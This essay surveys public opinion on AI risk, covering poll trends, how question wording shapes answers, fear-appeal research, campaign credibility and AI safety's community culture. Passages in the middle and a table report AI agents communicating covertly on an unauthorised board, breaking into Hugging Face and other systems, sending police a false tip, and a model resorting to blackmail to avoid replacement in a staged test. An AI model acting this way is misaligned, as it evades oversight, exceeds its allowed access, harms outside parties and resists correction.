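*Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data) notes that comparable figures over many years are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has one of the few regular series. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in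 2023. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The latest, 52%, is from 22–28 June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

Gallup's results on whether AI does more harm than good have moved more than Pew's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% from 2025 to 2026. The Gallup and Pew results can both be right, since a person may think chatbots do about as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about where AI is going. GovAI's research review, *What does the public think about AI*, also describes mixed evidence on whether people view AI positively and how that is changing.

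In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, and the figure was 43%. It was 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 43% again when YouGov asked in June 2025.

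By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. De Simone of PauseAI US had wanted to prevent this partisan split. A message about extinction that persuaded everyone equally would not produce such a split, which may owe more to President Trump's support for the industry.

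Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% held this view in a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May, while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a mid-September poll in which only half of voters agreed. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so these figures can't show whether opinion changed over the summer.

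### Wanting rules and caring about them

Support for regulation is broader than fear of catastrophe. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that 66% of respondents, including 61% of Republicans, wanted more regulation. The overall figure was up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less regulation. Navigator advises progressive campaigners, but nonpartisan pollsters get similar or higher figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

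In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that a growing share of people said regulation would reassure them, but its latest survey was in late 2024, before most of the campaigns and all of the break-ins that dominated the news in 2026. NatCen (2025), a British social research organisation, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of AI uses.

People who want rules doubt that politicians will write good ones. Labow reported that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. According to Navigator, the public would most trust independent experts from outside both government and industry to regulate AI. This preference helps groups asking for outside evaluation of developers.

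Far fewer people rank AI as a top issue than worry about it or support rules for it. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. People often give pollsters opinions they have never acted on, which may help explain why many who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to voters.

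Navigator found in October that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority than earlier in the year, although inflation and the economy still came first. Politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold weakly, so this change may matter more to advocacy groups than a further rise of a few points in the share of people concerned about AI.

### How wording changes the answer

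Advocates often describe public opinion as more hostile to AI than the polls show. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cited more than 20 polls and concluded that voters in both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Five of the polls came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and several others came from groups with a position on the subject. Most of the polls show large majorities for rules or slower development, but support for prohibition is far lower. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Public Citizen cited, 17% said that nobody should ever develop AI as capable as an expert, and another 40% wanted a halt until someone proved it controllable and safe. Public Citizen added the two figures and reported that 57% "reject" developing such AI under current conditions.

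Two polls from September 2026 show how much results depend on the answers offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. But Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of voters supported a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

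These results are compatible. People who mainly want AI to slow down can say so when a pollster offers that option, but when asked only whether they support a particular bill, many may back it as the closest thing to what they want. If all of Quinnipiac's 30% backed the bill, along with about four-fifths of the 47%, support would come to 68%. Advocacy groups could truthfully tell legislators that most voters support a pause, and industry lobbyists that most would prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

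Answers about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", roughly three times the share in The Argument's survey who thought extinction likely. People can be concerned about something because it is probable or because it would be terrible if it happened. Even questions about likelihood are hard to interpret. When YouGov asked in 2023 which threats were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 44% said AI and 25% said an alien invasion, so some respondents evidently call such threats likely quite readily.

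A pollster can also raise support by mentioning who is in favour. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said they supported one.

Still, polls by advocates are not always misleading. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question was easy to agree with because an off switch seems to have no downside, but the same percentage supported safety standards in a Quinnipiac poll when told that development might slow down.

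### Campaigns and the polls around them

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 16 September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

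Five weeks later, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Its supporters came from across the political spectrum. They also included five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted confirmation first that people could control it.

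That poll could not have measured the statement's effect, because it ran from 29 September to 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement came out (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Independent pollsters who repeated their questions give a better idea of what changed.

| Campaign or event | Last reading before it | First reading after it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, April 2023) | 43% (YouGov, November 2023) |
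| Book and superintelligence statement, September and October 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) | 52% (Pew, June 2026) |
| The same book and statement | 32% expect AI to affect society positively (YouGov, August 2025) | 26% (YouGov, January 2026) |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53%, little changed (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

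Fear of extinction was slightly lower six months after the 2023 extinction statement than before it. But YouGov conducted the earlier poll in April, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, so the letter may already have raised that figure. Pew recorded its 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and early August 2023. The extinction statement came in the last third of that period, after ChatGPT had spread to tens of millions of people, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI.

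Pew's series shows no visible effect from the book and statement of 2025, since a two-point rise is within the range of chance. The six-point fall in positive expectations is better evidence that opinion changed. YouGov surveyed 1,122 adults in August 2025 and 1,133 the following January (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026), and with samples of that size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five points. But the question covered every effect of AI on society, so people might have been thinking about fake videos or their children's homework. Economic fears may not have been the main reason, since YouGov (2026) found no significant change in views of AI's economic effect between September 2025 and February 2026.

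The effect of Coxon's resignation on public opinion is the hardest to isolate. Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic drew a surge of public attention, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, but within about a week Altman, Amodei and Trump had all spoken publicly about the danger or about slowing down. Polls begun in mid-September measured the combined effect of the resignation and these statements.

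Several polls found more alarm. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, and attributed this to AI leaders' warnings. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life may have stayed flat because people can grow more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about the software they use at work.

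Daily internet search figures would show more precisely when attention rose, but not whether people who looked up Coxon's name agreed with the warning or thought it ridiculous. Coxon was an employee rather than a campaigner, so the advocacy groups could take at most indirect credit for any effect.

### Jobs, electricity bills and runaway agents

People have reasons to worry about AI that have nothing to do with advocacy groups, and the most widespread is fear for jobs. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The rise was especially steep among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%, and that age group also had the largest increase in the belief that AI does more harm than good. A general loss of faith in AI could have caused both changes, but an advocacy campaign about extinction would not obviously affect the young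 most. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also reported pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, many of which have almost no AI safety groups.

Data centres make AI visible to people who never use it. In a poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% said higher electricity costs were their greatest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said lost jobs. Local opponents of data centres have their own organisers, and most of the 2026 ballot measures against the centres passed.

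Many more people have also tried AI tools. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of adults had used at least one major tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Frequent users were more worried than non-users in YouGov's 2023 survey of threats to humanity, with 63% concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Using a chatbot may persuade people that AI is powerful, or people who follow technology closely may be more likely both to use AI and to hear warnings about it.

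In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models breaking into outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, and in October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

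These events gave people a reason to believe warnings that had sounded like science fiction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

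But in May, two months before the first break-in, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, so the incidents cannot explain that view. Nor did the incidents make autonomous AI the public's main fear. At the end of September, 52% told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

Advocates may have influenced how the public understood the incidents. People who had already heard that AI systems might escape human control could see the July attack as confirmation, whereas others might have seen an ordinary hack. If so, the campaigns and the incidents together changed opinion more than either would have alone, and nobody can fully separate their effects.

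### How to measure a campaign's effect

A rise in public concern about AI after a campaign does not show that the campaign caused it, because concern might have risen anyway. Groups also tend to launch campaigns when AI is already in the news and journalists are more likely to cover a campaign. This makes campaigns look more effective than they are.

Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar people whom the campaign did not reach. A group that buys advertising could choose at random which cities receive it and survey people in every city before and after. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the levels of concern before and after in the cities with advertising, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the levels in the other cities, the estimated effect is

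(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁).

Suppose a group advertises in randomly chosen areas, and concern rises from 50% to 58% there and from 50% to 55% elsewhere. The campaign added three points, though comparing only before and after would suggest eight. The areas are chosen at random because the group would otherwise probably advertise where people were already becoming receptive.

When opinion is divided about evenly, a pollster with two surveys of 1,100 people each can reliably detect only changes of about six points or more. Detecting a three-point change would take about 4,400 people in each survey, and more if people in the same city tend to think alike. Many of the polls on AI are therefore too small to rule out a modest effect from the 2023 statement or the 2025 book.

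Researchers can't randomly assign a resignation, but if a survey happens to be under way when one occurs, they can compare people who answered just before the news with similar people who answered just after it. If a pollster was interviewing people when Coxon resigned, those answers could show the immediate effect, before Altman, Amodei and Trump joined in. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. Laboratory experiments that show people different messages can test whether a warning persuades those who read it, but they can't measure how many people a real campaign reaches.

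Even a good field experiment would miss slower kinds of influence. Amodei encountered early advocates' arguments long before he helped found Anthropic. When he and other executives repeated such warnings on national news in 2026, people in every city could hear them, including in cities where no campaign had bought advertising.

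## Whether alarm persuades, and what it costs

Some advocates expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and critics accuse them of frightening people into agreement. The accusation is fair when advocates choose a claim for its effect on listeners and go beyond what they know. Even a calm statement that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone would terrify anyone who believed it, but it would be a fair warning if the evidence supported the figure.

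Outsiders can check whether a speaker admits uncertainty, makes claims that could turn out to be wrong, and reports good news as well as bad, even though they can't know what the speaker really believes. A sample advertisement in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) admits no uncertainty. It opens by saying that within five years AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". Anyone can check that claim in 2031, but the script names no forecaster and gives no range. In May 2025, Amodei warned in a widely quoted statement that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, which is a far smaller share of all jobs. The firm, which does polling for Democrats, presented the script as an example of the messages that win Democrats support.

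Some warnings mix claims that readers can check with claims they can't. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a forum post about an Anthropic model, describes an AI that can "break into almost any computer on Earth". Few readers could test that, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public. The post also says the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which is easier to check because software companies usually announce their fixes.

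Reporting good news is harder for a group that raises money by warning of danger. METR reported some in July 2025, when it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In November 2025, he said his own forecast had moved later, to around 2030.

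### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed that people respond to one in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they act against the danger. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

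A more frightening message makes people less likely to act once the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the remedy, a point Witte (1995) called the "critical point" in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

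Offering people a remedy is not enough if they feel safe. In 1988 American officials said 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but most people ignored the advice because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

AI safety groups have a harder job than health campaigners. A person worried about skin cancer can put on sunscreen, but nobody can take a similar precaution against superintelligence. The groups have to persuade people that a vote or a letter would help, and whether it does depends on what millions of other people and several governments do. Witte counted angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of managing their fear rather than the danger. But groups like PauseAI recommend protest as a way to reduce the danger, so Witte's model needs some adjustment before it fits a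 political campaign.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 comparisons from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29. Here *d* is the difference between the average scores of people who received the message and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the first group scores higher than a random person from the second is

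Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.29 this is about 58%, compared with 50% for a message that has no effect.

Messages that told people they could do something effective had an average effect of 0.43, or 62%. Messages without that assurance still had an effect of 0.21, or 56%. This supports Witte's view that efficacy matters but contradicts the stronger claim that fear backfires without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 comparisons tested this. Fear worked better when the message asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when it asked for a new habit. If the same is true in politics, fear should be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a movement for years.

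Most of this evidence is about health. Only 13 of the comparisons concerned the environment or society, and their average effect could plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.45. In about four-fifths of the comparisons, researchers measured the result on the same day, so the effects may not last. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study frightening images and text made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Individual messages can also backfire even if the average one doesn't. In an experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

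### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

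In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

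In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did, and the third experiment gave a similar result. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms than the control group did. The exception was the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

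The participants in those experiments could rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. California has enacted both SB 53 and limits on children's use of chatbots, so fear of catastrophe did not stop legislators there from acting on present harms, though they might have done more without it.

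*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions some critics' belief that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the investment could then have made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that abstract warnings could distract people if the speaker also dismissed current harms, as Max Tegmark came close to doing.

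Concern about other problems can also distract people from AI extinction risk. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of respondents agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked people who disagreed to explain why, 36% said other priorities, often climate change, were more important (Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*).

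### Which messages move people

Advocacy groups want to know which messages make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI's risks. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Extinction came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

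Extinction messages could rank last and still have some effect, because participants had to reject something in every question. Participants also only reported which messages appealed to them, and nobody observed whether they later signed a petition or called a legislator. People in focus groups cared about the winning theme, jobs, but rarely saw it as a reason for political action because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

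Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction partly with a theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death. But Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three predictions from that theory, using many messages that mentioned death, and found no support for any of them. People may instead find extinction from AI hard to believe.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that support this simpler explanation. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. In late July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and learning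 about it made later dangers seem much more plausible to them.

Engagious, a messaging firm, did not name the sponsor of this work. It ran focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not account for all the difference. Participants in the first round also supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, an advocacy group can win support for testing or a shutdown switch without convincing anyone that AI might end humanity.

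British research also suggests that it helps to propose a remedy. In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, people rated five policy messages as they listened. The strongest messages stated who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. According to Stone's *UK AI Compass Report*, philanthropic donors funded the wider study, which surveyed 2,911 adults.

A long discussion can change minds more than a slogan, at least among people who choose to attend one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. No self-described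 experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them. The audience was already unusually worried before the event. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change would have lasted, or how much came from wanting to agree with the speakers.

Vivid stories do not always help. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 participants, parents read either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future, which for some was written as if from their own child. The letters did no better than the report at increasing support for climate policies or willingness to donate.

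### When predictions fail

People judge a source of warnings partly by its record. The record on AI includes warnings from companies and researchers as well as campaigners.

| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999: Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 | No such war took place |
| 2008: The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI would try to preserve itself unless its designers prevented it | In a staged test in 2025, an Anthropic model usually resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement |
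| 2016: Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 |
| 2018: Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere warned that AI could soon automate cyberattacks | In 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 targets |
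| February 2019: OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing misuse | It released the model nine months later and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |
| 2023–24: Officials and researchers warned that AI fakes could disrupt the 2024 elections | Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections |

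The warnings that proved right described a kind of behaviour or attack without giving an exact date. Such warnings are more likely to come true than precise forecasts, so they deserve less credit. They were still useful, because engineers could have prepared for automated attacks without knowing the year. Safety groups had also warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

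A few failed predictions can badly damage a group's credibility. Suppose a listener thinks a group is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that 70% of its predictions come true, or alarmist, meaning that only 30% do. One failed prediction lowers the chance that the group is reliable from 50% to 30%, and a second lowers it to about 16%.

Giving probabilities offers a group's credibility some protection. If a group gives each of ten separate dangers a 10% chance, on average nine should not happen, and listeners who remember the figure have no reason to think worse of the group. A group that confidently predicts all ten will look foolish. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This is unfair to *AI 2027*, which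 has two endings, including one that leaves people in control, but readers can easily remember a dramatic scenario as a firm prediction.

The public can only see a warning of extinction fail or remain unsettled, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if it came true. Groups that want people to judge them on their record therefore need to predict smaller events that would happen earlier, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer.

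Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread dates after 1999. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

### Fatalism and party politics

Witte's model suggests that a warning is most likely to produce fatalism when it describes a terrible threat and offers no remedy. Yudkowsky came close to this in an April 2022 essay, in which he treated humanity's failure to control AI as nearly certain and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity". The 2025 book is no less frightening, but in it Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and suggest how readers can help bring one about.

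A demand does little to prevent fatalism if people think it can't be met. In the Engagious groups, some liberals expected companies to ignore new rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would carry on if America restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Advocacy groups campaigning for a treaty may therefore need to put as much effort into explaining how inspectors would catch cheating as into describing the danger.

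A message can also persuade one party and put off the other. Blue Rose Research analysed tests of more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, called the firm's presentation "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF receives money from technology companies, but its description is fair because the presentation openly measures messages by how much they help Democrats.

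Public opinion on AI started out less divided by party than opinion on climate. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology predicted attitudes to climate science much better than it predicted attitudes to AI. A survey report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to consider the public's interests. Messages that turn AI into a Democratic cause may win votes for Democrats, but a strong federal law will probably need some Republican votes in the Senate.

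### Alarm as advertising

A developer that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. Anthropic at first judged Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Sam Altman responded on a podcast (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*), comparing Anthropic to someone who threatens to drop a bomb on people and then offers them "a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026)).

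Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June 2026, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry's claims, took the release as evidence that the earlier alarm had been overblown. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings and that the company had now "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale.

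The release does not show that the warning was false. The selected organisations had two months to repair their software, and guardrails may make a model safer to sell. Anthropic also gave up two months of wider sales, which a company using fear purely as advertising would have less reason to do. But the warning may have been both accurate and good for business. Altman, too, had a commercial reason to mock it, and OpenAI had made a similar announcement about GPT-2 seven years earlier.

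Advocacy groups often quote executives' warnings, as the four nonprofits did in their November lawsuit. An admission by the person selling a product seems like strong evidence of danger. But it also repeats the company's claim that its product is extraordinarily powerful, and listeners who distrust the company may discount both the admission and the claim. An outside test or a documented incident avoids that problem, which may be one reason the Hugging Face attack persuaded conservatives in the Engagious groups when the warnings of three executives had not.

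### The ethics of frightening people

Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to say so plainly. A doctor who called a dangerous tumour a minor concern, even out of kindness, would mislead the patient. A softer message chosen because it tests better can also hide what the speaker believes. Even an unlikely danger can justify a warning. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

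A speaker can sincerely believe that AI will kill everyone and still be wrong. A doctor who gives a grim diagnosis can usually point to a scan, but experts who study AI disagree widely about the chance of extinction. A speaker who says "we will all die" without mentioning that disagreement leaves out something listeners need to judge for themselves. Strong language also reaches children and anxious people who can do little about AI, and in rare cases a listener may take it as a reason for violence.

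*How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some researchers object to deliberately evoking fear even in health campaigns. It also cites a pooled analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harm of not preventing it. An AI group could similarly describe what safety rules would make possible, such as medical tools that doctors can trust, though people who think everyone may soon die would probably find this evasive.

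Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people over jobs and children, partly to create demand for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Many advocates care about all of these harms, and they can honestly start with the one that matters most to their audience. But a parent who joins a campaign to protect teenagers from chatbots has not agreed to a halt in AI research. If the campaign later uses that parent's name to support a halt, it will mislead both the parent and the legislators who count its supporters.

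## Whether the groups become rigid or extreme

Advocates who expect a catastrophe may stop listening to people who doubt it, and some of their followers may lose patience with lawful protest. Either would make the groups a worse check on developers, because officials have little reason to trust a group that never admits a mistake, and a company can use one violent supporter to discredit all its critics.

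Complaints that the groups are closed-minded mostly concern the organisations that grew out of Yudkowsky's institute and effective altruism. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative came to AI from consumer and child-safety campaigns, so most of the evidence for these complaints does not apply to them.

### How a small community filters out doubt

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a student joins a university club, reads a book about superintelligence, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger, and then learns about safety research from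 the same community's forums.

In AI safety, the same small circle often runs the forums, teaches the courses and advises the donors, which goes beyond the training every profession gives its newcomers. Transformer reported that researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a leading site for alignment research, must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they already work on alignment professionally.

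A mild preference at each stage can produce a lopsided community. Suppose 500 newcomers think AI will probably cause a catastrophe and 500 doubt it. They pass in turn through a forum, a training scheme and a funder, each of which accepts 40% of the believers who reach it and 20% of the doubters. At the end, 32 believers and four doubters remain. No stage shuts doubters out completely, but each doubles the ratio of believers to doubters, which rises from 1:1 to 8:1.

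People in the field have made similar complaints. The research nonprofit FAR AI published McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, nine said it relied too much on abstract theory. Eight called it too insular, with examples including dismissing AI ethics researchers, avoiding academic journals and using off-putting jargon. Four said people deferred too readily to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When many people copy their estimates from a few thinkers, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what those thinkers had.

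The interviewees also disagreed a good deal. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two rejected it. Three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported it. But McLean approached only people who already took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Many interviewees criticised Yudkowsky's institute, and nobody from it was available to reply.

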